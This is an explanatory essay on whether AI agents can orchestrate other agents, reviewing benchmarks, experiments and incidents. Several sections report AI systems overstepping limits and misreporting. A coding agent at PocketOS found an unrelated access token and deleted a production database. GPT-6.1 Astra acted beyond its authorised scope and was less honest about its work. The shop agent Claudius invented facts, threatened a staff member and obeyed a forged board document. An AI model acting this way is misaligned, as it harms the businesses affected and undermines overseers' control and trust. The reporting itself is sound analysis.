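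Sameness is a bigger problem in a multi-agent system because adding similar agents doesn't add independent chances of a good idea. Suppose each worker has a 20% chance of noticing that the trustees want an explanation. If five workers notice things independently, the chance that at least one will notice this is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. If all five run on the same model and miss the same things, the chance stays at 20%. Real groups fall somewhere in between. An orchestrator on the same model makes the problem worse, because it is likely to miss what the workers missed and may treat five matching answers as confirmation.

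Part of this problem is easy to fix. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the variety of answers. Jiang and colleagues would rather have developers train models to vary their answers by default, so that users don't have to prompt for it. But in a multi-agent system, the orchestrator writes the workers' instructions and can give each worker a different starting point without involving the account manager, although someone still has to choose among the results.

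### Answers to other people's questions

Models' mathematical work in 2026 makes it hard to argue that they only repeat what they have read. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test based on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

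GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000. The results under the fixed budget probably understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. One earlier AI proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines long in Lean.

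In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from this release.

Some of the manuscripts can be trusted more than others. Many come with Lean proofs, which rule out a gap in the argument as long as the formal statement matches the original problem. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the results without such proofs. Mathematicians have to read those, which is a lot of work when there are 722 manuscripts in the collection.

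Lean can't check originality, and a correct proof may be less original than it looks. In August, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on long-standing open problems. Its first press release claimed that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Experts who went through the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

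But an agent that borrows ideas may still be original. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as creative, and human mathematicians work that way all the time. Epoch AI says in its paper on the Erdős test that recombining known results can be legitimate research, and that it can be hard to tell how much of a solution is recombination. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane that had been open for 80 years. One mathematician, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, credited AI with "original ingenious ideas".

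By Boden's criteria, a solution to one of Bloom's problems is new to the world, because no complete solution existed, and valuable, because Bloom included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. But Astra spent 15 hours on problem 74 because Erdős had posed it and Bloom had put it on the list, not because Astra had judged it worth solving. The test does not measure the skill of asking good questions, on which much of Erdős's own reputation rests.

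People's sense of which problems are promising seems to be valuable to those who run the models. In remarks that Willison (2026) reposted, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions.

### A search for something interesting

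A case from September 2026 comes closer to testing whether agents can decide what is worth doing. Biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

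People chose the enzyme family and the database, but agents decided which of the thousands of examples deserved a closer look. By Anthropic's account, nobody had told them to look for the pattern they found. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the company's scientists did not describe their exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the agents had on what counted as "interesting".

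Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worried that their material had been used to train it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out that no public evidence shows the agents drew on Mestre's work.

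If Mestre and Anthropic are both telling the truth, the finding was, in Boden's terms, new to Claude but not to the world. That would still be evidence of the originality an orchestrator needs, because the agents would have independently picked out something that specialists had thought worth four years of work. If Mestre's unpublished material did reach the model, the case is evidence of very little.

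The value of the finding is also uncertain. Anthropic's own scientists judged it worth announcing and did the laboratory experiments, but they don't yet know what the system does. Outside experts called the finding intriguing but preliminary, and no peer-reviewed journal had published it when Scripps News reported the dispute.

### Research with a score and without one

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 gave agents research projects in AI. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different. In one, the agents could see how well they were doing after every attempt, while in the other they had to judge that for themselves.

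In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The human researchers chose the behaviours and the tests for them, and a separate program ran the tests and returned a score. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

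Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the people submitted one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts.

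The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores. So when a person has defined the target and a program can measure progress, having a person also choose the starting idea may not improve the results.

These agents didn't try especially varied approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. This didn't seem to hurt them, as groups that explored more widely scored no better. When the researchers accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel enough, the novelty score of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. The more novel method did at least as well on the tests the agents were trying to improve, but did worse in a separate audit of the trained model's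 behaviour. On power-seeking, the same filter produced a method that did much better in the audit. An orchestrator can therefore ask for novelty, but it still has to find out whether the novel idea is any good.

Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents need a test to work against. If a kind of bad behaviour is new or rare and nobody has written a test for it, the agents have nothing to improve. Throughout the experiment, a person decided which behaviours deserved a test.

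In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no score to optimize. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. The papers' authors stated the questions without hinting at an approach. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 and computing power for experiments to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. The original authors then graded the two results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

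A shortage of ideas was less of a problem than the agents' tendency to drop good hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The authors scored originality at 3 and 2 out of 4, no lower than the other qualities they rated, and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agent working on personas had planned to try three methods over about 42 hours, but after some basic positive results with the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing and concluded that no such signal would work, which one author called "a huge leap".

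The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying another approach, and both finished with time left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent. This was a failure of orchestration, because each agent could have sent subagents to work on something else but kept assigning work to a project that its own reviewer had marked as weak.

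Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they hadn't yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The researchers disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck on an early conclusion.

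The quarterly report is more like the second experiment than the first, because no program can score whether the trustees will trust the firm more after reading it. An orchestrator might well think of a frank explanation, try one awkward paragraph, and go back to last quarter's cheerful letter with a few caveats added. The account manager could prevent this by asking for several different proposals for what the report should achieve, and picking one before any worker starts. People are also poor judges of untested ideas, as the reviewers' scores in 2025 showed, but the account manager has spoken to the trustees. Choosing from a short list takes a few minutes and leaves the rest of the coordination to the orchestrator.

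## Can agents judge what to do when instructions run out?

Even after the account manager has decided what the quarterly report should achieve, the orchestrator will meet situations that nobody planned for. Suppose the report is ready to send, but yesterday the fund's largest holding lost 40% of its value because its auditors found fraud. The quarter ended two weeks ago, so every figure in the report is correct and the draft passes every check. The account manager would still hold the report back and phone the trustees, because a calm letter about last quarter would seem absurd to them that morning. This takes context-sensitive judgement, the ability to see which features of a situation matter when no rule settles what to do.

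An orchestrator that sends the email anyway may never have received news of the fraud, because the worker on the market commentary searched only for news from the quarter. Or it may have read about the fraud and dismissed it as outside the reporting period. If it lacked the news, a search just before sending would solve the problem. If it dismissed the news, more information won't help, and the firm has to train or instruct the agent differently or leave the decision to a person. To find out which happened, the firm could repeat the run with the news included and see whether the email still goes out. The news should be one headline among a hundred, since an orchestrator that gets it on its own can guess that it matters.

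### Why rules may not be enough

The philosophical case against machine judgement starts from Immanuel Kant's eighteenth-century point that applying a rule takes a skill that further rules can't supply. Even if the firm tells the orchestrator to hold the report when anything important happens before it goes out, the orchestrator still has to recognise what is important, and a rule about importance would take the same skill to apply.

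Michael Polanyi added that people often can't state the rules they follow. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can recognise a face among thousands but can't say how. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out how cyclists keep their balance. They steer into the fall, and the curvature they need for a given tilt is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help them ride. If the account manager's sense of what would upset the trustees is also tacit, the manager can't write it into a brief.

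Programmers struggle to automate a task when nobody can state its rules, a problem the economist David Autor later called Polanyi's paradox. But Autor also saw machine learning as a possible way round it. Developers train a language model on examples, from which it can pick up regularities that nobody has written down, much as a cyclist does. So Polanyi's argument is much stronger against hand-written programs than against language models.

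In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the skill at calculation that he thought computers have, from judgement, which is deliberation that takes responsibility for getting the actual situation right. He counted machine learning as reckoning. For Smith, a system with judgement has to know the difference between its representation of the world and the world itself, and has to care when the two don't match. An orchestrator may process the entry "client: pension fund" correctly without caring about the pensioners.

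If Smith means an inner state, no performance test could prove him wrong, and the argument has little bearing on who should coordinate a report. But not caring ought to have observable effects, and a claim about those can be tested. A system that doesn't care whether its file matches reality should often fail to check, especially when checking is tedious and nobody has asked for it.

Some evidence suggests that no fixed boundary keeps models from doing tasks that need judgement. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from a US government list of what jobs involve. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across all kinds of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. If machines could not do tasks that need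 judgement, we might expect AI to improve on other tasks but not on those. This is only weak evidence against Smith, because the researchers chose tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, attributes agents' uneven performance to how easily someone can check their work. Software passes or fails its tests, usually within minutes, and developers can train models on that signal. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the answer. In long-term planning, nobody has a correct plan to compare with, and early errors compound with every later step. On this account, poor judgement comes from a lack of good training signals and may be fixable. But planning is a large part of an orchestrator's job, and it is one of the areas where agents' judgement is weakest.

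### Paid work with a clear brief

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can do jobs that freelancers were paid to do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and about $580 each.

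The agent must complete the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes a three-point scale on which work fails, meets the professional's standard or exceeds it. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The main metric is the automation rate, the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

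*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the test, reported a top rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described large gains by the newest models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5's score covers only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish. If it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and will probably soon be out of date, since the top score had more than quadrupled in eight months.

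Even so, the best agent in July fell short on more than four-fifths of the projects. When the index launched in 2025, its makers found that many failures came from plain defects. Agents handed over corrupt files, left out parts of the job or produced amateurish work. Some deliverables were inconsistent, for example showing a house that looked different from one view to the next.

Many of these are failures of skill, since an agent may know what a good animation needs but be unable to make one. But a client shouldn't have to specify that the file must open or that the house must stay the same. Freelancers check this because they can picture the client trying to use the work. This is close to what Smith meant by caring about the world behind the representation.

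The index can't settle whether agents have judgement, because its projects require little of it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two similar tests and finds their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to accompany real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would show that AI can do whole jobs. A freelancer with a good brief already knows what the client wants, but the account manager's one-line request for an updated quarterly report gave much less guidance.

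### A shop with an AI manager

Running a shop leaves far more decisions to an agent than a freelance project does. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, reordered goods and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs for help with restocking. Claudius didn't know that Andon Labs also played the wholesaler.

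Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It refused to sell sensitive items, and it started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. But the shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value.

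Some losses came from missing information, since Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research. In other cases, it had the information but didn't act on it. A customer pointed out that its $3 Coke Zero was next to a staff fridge with free Coke Zero, but Claudius kept selling it. Another offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

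The discounts are harder to classify. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them asked whether this made sense, since employees were 99% of its customers, it called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have given too much weight to the next customer's request for a discount, or it may have forgotten the plan, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once and it relied on notes. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests, and also described memory as a substantial problem.

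Claudius also invented facts. On 31 March, it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after writing notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

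*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic continued the experiment with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and check prices on suppliers' websites. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. A person still had to approve purchases. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

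Anthropic counts the required procedures among its most effective changes. They mainly make sure the agent has the information it needs, since an agent that has just looked up the cost is less likely to sell below it. But it isn't clear how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

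To curb Claudius's generosity, Anthropic gave it an AI manager, Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But while Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and the shop gave up all the revenue on both. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its manager.

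Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. A manager as eager to please as its employee will approve most of what the employee wants to give away. Clothius, an agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was a more useful addition. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a separate job and left Claudius to focus on food and drink.

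The remaining mistakes had different causes. When an engineer proposed fixing a price for onions in January, Cash drew up a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. A 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the deal as soon as an employee mentioned the law, so its only problem seems to have been not knowing about it. But when another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone.

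Both agents were also poor at deciding whom to believe. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had backed "Big Dawg", then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed the name. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and people had to restore Cash to the role.

Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agents in the newspaper's own newsroom. The newspaper reported that Claudius received an official-looking document, obviously written by AI, which claimed that the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it on to Cash, and after the two discussed it, Cash accepted it and everything in the shop was free again. The second agent provided no protection here because neither agent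 checked whether the document was genuine.

These were models from 2025, many of their customers were trying to fool them, and no human shopkeeper served the same customers for comparison. Even after the first phase lost money, Anthropic wrote that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, since they would only have to match human performance at a lower cost. After the second phase, it reported that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, partly to deliver goods and partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

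### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent made a bad decision that affected businesses that had not agreed to be part of an experiment. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had given a routine task to an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where engineers test changes before making them in production, the live system that customers use.

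The agent found that some login credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single command that deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been recovered.

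The agent guessed wrong because it didn't know that the deletion would reach production. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, didn't know what it could do either. But guessing at all was bad judgement, because the agent could have checked or asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't verified this. If the chance of hitting production had been only 1%, and repairing the damage took 300 hours, the expected loss would have been three hours, whereas asking Crane would have taken about a minute.

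The agent also had a rule that almost covered the case. It quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands in git, the software that engineers use to track changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. Any engineer would see that its purpose did. The agent made that connection itself afterwards, when it called the deletion "far worse than a force push", a git command that can overwrite other people's work. So the model could apply the rule sensibly when Crane asked about it, but it didn't do so when it mattered. (The explanation is text that the model produced after the event, and it may not describe what actually led to the command.)

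Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the company hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. He also argued that a person knows production and staging are different even when the software treats them alike, whereas an agent often doesn't. Railway had an interest in blaming the agent, and Crane in blaming his suppliers, but Abdelwahab's description fits what the agent did. Smith's theory also predicts this sort of failure, since the agent acted on its picture of the system without checking the system itself.

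Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was at his computer during the deletion but understood what had happened only when his phone filled with messages about failing systems. A delay would have helped much more than watching the agent did. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands. Crane also wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't give, because a model may not follow written instructions. Both measures make it much less likely that one bad decision will destroy a company's data, though neither improves the agent's judgement.

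### More capable and less restrained

Crane stressed that he had been using the best model on the market, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a better one would not necessarily have known when to stop. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) describes how the company cancelled the model's planned October release after internal testing. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its immediate predecessor at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It went ahead without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done.

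Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant how a model pursues a task when it hits friction. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. The agent at PocketOS wasn't lazy either. When it met an obstacle, it searched through unrelated files until it found a way past. A good employee can usually tell whether an obstacle was put there on purpose, but training a model to persist may teach it to get round obstacles in general, including deliberate ones.

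This evidence is limited because it compares one model with its predecessor, on internal tests whose scores OpenAI did not give. A model that oversteps might also have recognised the limit and ignored it, rather than misjudged what it was allowed to do. This would be worse for a supervisor, because more context would not help and the model's own reports might hide what it had done.

The problem delayed OpenAI only briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that the company was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI described as its most capable model for complex professional projects. OpenAI evidently considered this version safe enough to sell. But an update that makes a model more capable can also make it worse at respecting limits, so a firm that upgrades its orchestrator has to retest whether the orchestrator stops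 where it should.

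## How well do AI orchestrators coordinate other agents?

An orchestrator that stops where it should can still coordinate other agents badly. Masters and colleagues, who proposed an AI manager for whole projects, also tested how well a language model coordinates agents.

### Twenty simulated projects

They describe the manager's job as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several players act at once, chance affects the outcome and nobody sees everything. The manager sees the task graph, the available workers and the messages sent so far. It may not see the contents of a document or a worker's detailed log unless it asks for them. It may also not know how the client ranks speed, cost and quality, and the client can change that ranking halfway through. In the quarterly report, the orchestrator would see that the cover letter was finished, but it would have to open the letter to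 find the wrong benchmark.

At each step the manager can inspect, replan or delegate. It earns its main reward for finishing the project, adjusted for time, cost and quality, and loses points for breaking constraints. A worker may earn its reward for something narrower, such as finishing its own task on time, so it can score well even when the project goes badly.

Masters and colleagues built a project simulator and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, manage 20 projects, including a marketing campaign, an airline launch and a contract negotiation. The workers were AI agents and simulated people. Each project ran five times, and the manager could take at most 100 actions per run. One version of the manager reasoned before every action. Another assigned every task to a worker at the start and then took no further action. A third, included for comparison, had to use a randomly chosen type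 of action each time.

| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before every action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Acts at random | 0.135 | 0.432 |

The manager that stopped managing after the first step reached far more of its goals than the one that kept reasoning. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. The reasoning manager's workers completed 80% of the tasks it generated, but much of that work didn't help reach the goal. Its projects were also slow, taking 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks waited for simulated people to finish earlier ones. Assigning everything at once shortened 16 of the 20 projects and cut almost 83 hours from the marketing campaign.

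The reasoning manager followed more of the rules, with a clear advantage in projects that consist mostly of documents and audits. In those projects, it scored 0.579 for constraint adherence, compared with 0.419 for assigning everything at the start. In projects that mostly require completing many tasks, such as the airline launch, assigning everything at the start led on goal completion by 0.373. A pension fund's report involves both kinds of work. Handing out all six tasks on the first morning would probably get the report finished sooner, but nobody would check along the way which benchmark each worker was using.

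These results are little help in judging how a person would have done, because no human manager ran the same projects. The simulated people's working speed also affects how much a manager loses by waiting for them. And the simulator supplied a task graph at the start, which helps a manager that only has to assign tasks. Scores varied a lot between projects, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for goal completion.

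GPT-5 is also an old model now. It split tasks 14 times as often as the even older GPT-4.1 and added 26 times as many dependencies, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for status updates. GPT-5 reached more goals, but the delays and broken constraints remained. A newer model might manage these projects much better, but Masters and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that more active management is better.

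### When a team beats one agent

A firm can also give the whole job to one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares this option with four kinds of team. In independent teams, several agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In decentralised teams, the agents debate each other. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, and hybrid teams have both an orchestrator and some direct contact between the workers.

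The latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, team structure and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the best being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All structures had the same tools, instructions and total number of reasoning rounds, so an agent working alone could reason for more rounds than any member of a team.

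| Benchmark | Success of one agent | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | about 0% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |

The changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. An agent working alone had to search news and company filings in turn and never got far with either. The orchestrator assigned the news to one worker, the filings to another and the effects on the company's operations to a third, then combined their findings. Each worker could start without the others' results.

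Every kind of team did badly at Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from raw materials. To craft a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto a grid and presses a button. The orchestrator assigned one worker to look up the recipe, a second to handle the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do. The agents' messages to each other used up rounds that a single agent would have spent on the task.

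By this standard, an orchestrator suits only some parts of the quarterly report. Separate workers can handle the market commentary and the fund's return, but splitting the cover letter among three workers would not work well.

Kim and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes to performance. Leaving out the other factors, its estimate of what more agents contribute is proportional to:

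$$0.040 - 0.236 \times P$$

Here P is the success rate of one agent, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that adding agents will worsen performance, because there is less room for improvement while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The 45% figure is rough because the 0.040 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The table supports it only above 45%. An orchestrator lowered performance on all three benchmarks where a single agent already succeeded more often than that. On the three benchmarks below that level, it helped greatly on one, made no difference on another and lowered performance on the third. A single agent's low score therefore doesn't justify adding an orchestrator unless the work also splits into independent parts.

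### How errors spread through a team

In the study, independent agents had an error amplification factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure for orchestrators to the fact that results are checked before they reach the final answer. Independent teams have no such check, so any agent's errors go straight into the answer.

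The factor of 17 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produce as they work, of how much extra work the team's coordination failures cause. It does not mean that the team gives 17 times as many wrong answers. Teams of independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams failed 63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18 times as often. Across all four kinds of team, this ratio of failure rates was between about 1.1 and 1.3.

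An earlier version of the study covered 180 configurations. The later version added software repairs and command-line tasks, and some findings weakened. The large gain in finance and the large losses in Minecraft remain. The error factor doesn't predict performance once the formula includes the other measures of coordination. In a simple analysis of the original four benchmarks, communication overhead hurt performance significantly more on tasks with many tools, but across all six, the effect could be due to chance.

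The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Its abstract describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". On the two added benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of configurations. The full formula picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at choosing between structures than at predicting how well any of them will do.

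### Paying for more work

Kim and colleagues held the amount of reasoning constant, but a firm that needs a good report may be willing to pay for more. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra spending improved results. They gave agents a program's documentation and a copy they could run but not look inside, and had them write a new program that behaved the same way. Hidden tests scored the result. The 200 original programs ranged from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. Most experiments used GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells in a strong version called Sol, a middle one called Terra and a cheap one called Luna.

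Teams led by an orchestrator, usually with four or five workers, beat a single agent. They also cost three to seven times as much and generally took longer. To see where the money was best spent, the researchers calculated the points a team gained for each extra dollar:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{team's score} - \text{single agent's score}}{\text{team's cost} - \text{single agent's cost}}$$

A Sol orchestrator gained 1.4 points for each extra $100 when it used Sol workers at every stage, and 3.8 points when it used them only for planning and then wrote and tested the program itself. Using workers only for planning led to an equally good final score at half the cost. During planning, which was mostly exploration, each worker ran the original program in different ways and reported how it behaved, so the orchestrator had much more information before it wrote any code.

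Delegating exploration was even better value with cheap workers. With Luna workers exploring, the Sol orchestrator gained 51 points per $100, although its total gain was just under half of what it achieved with Sol workers. When Luna workers wrote the code, it lost 12 points per $100 and scored below a Sol agent working alone. A strong orchestrator could use weak workers' observations, but when they wrote the code, it had to integrate what they produced.

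The orchestrator's ability limited how well the team performed. With Luna workers throughout, replacing a Luna orchestrator with Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. The team led by Terra still scored 10.3% below Sol working alone. Adding explorers kept improving results up to 16 workers, the most the researchers tried, while adding programmers and testers stopped helping after four. Letting agents message each other during the work didn't improve results. Most messages were progress reports to an orchestrator that would receive the finished work anyway.

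The best use of workers depends on the job. On a smaller benchmark that provided the program's layout in advance, workers were most useful for writing the code. The orchestrator also had an unusual advantage on the main benchmark, where it could compare its work with the original program at any time. The AI manager in Anthropic's shop had nothing similar to check a discount against. For the quarterly report, the closest match would be to have cheap workers gather the client's history, the fund's transactions and the market news, and one strong agent write the whole report.

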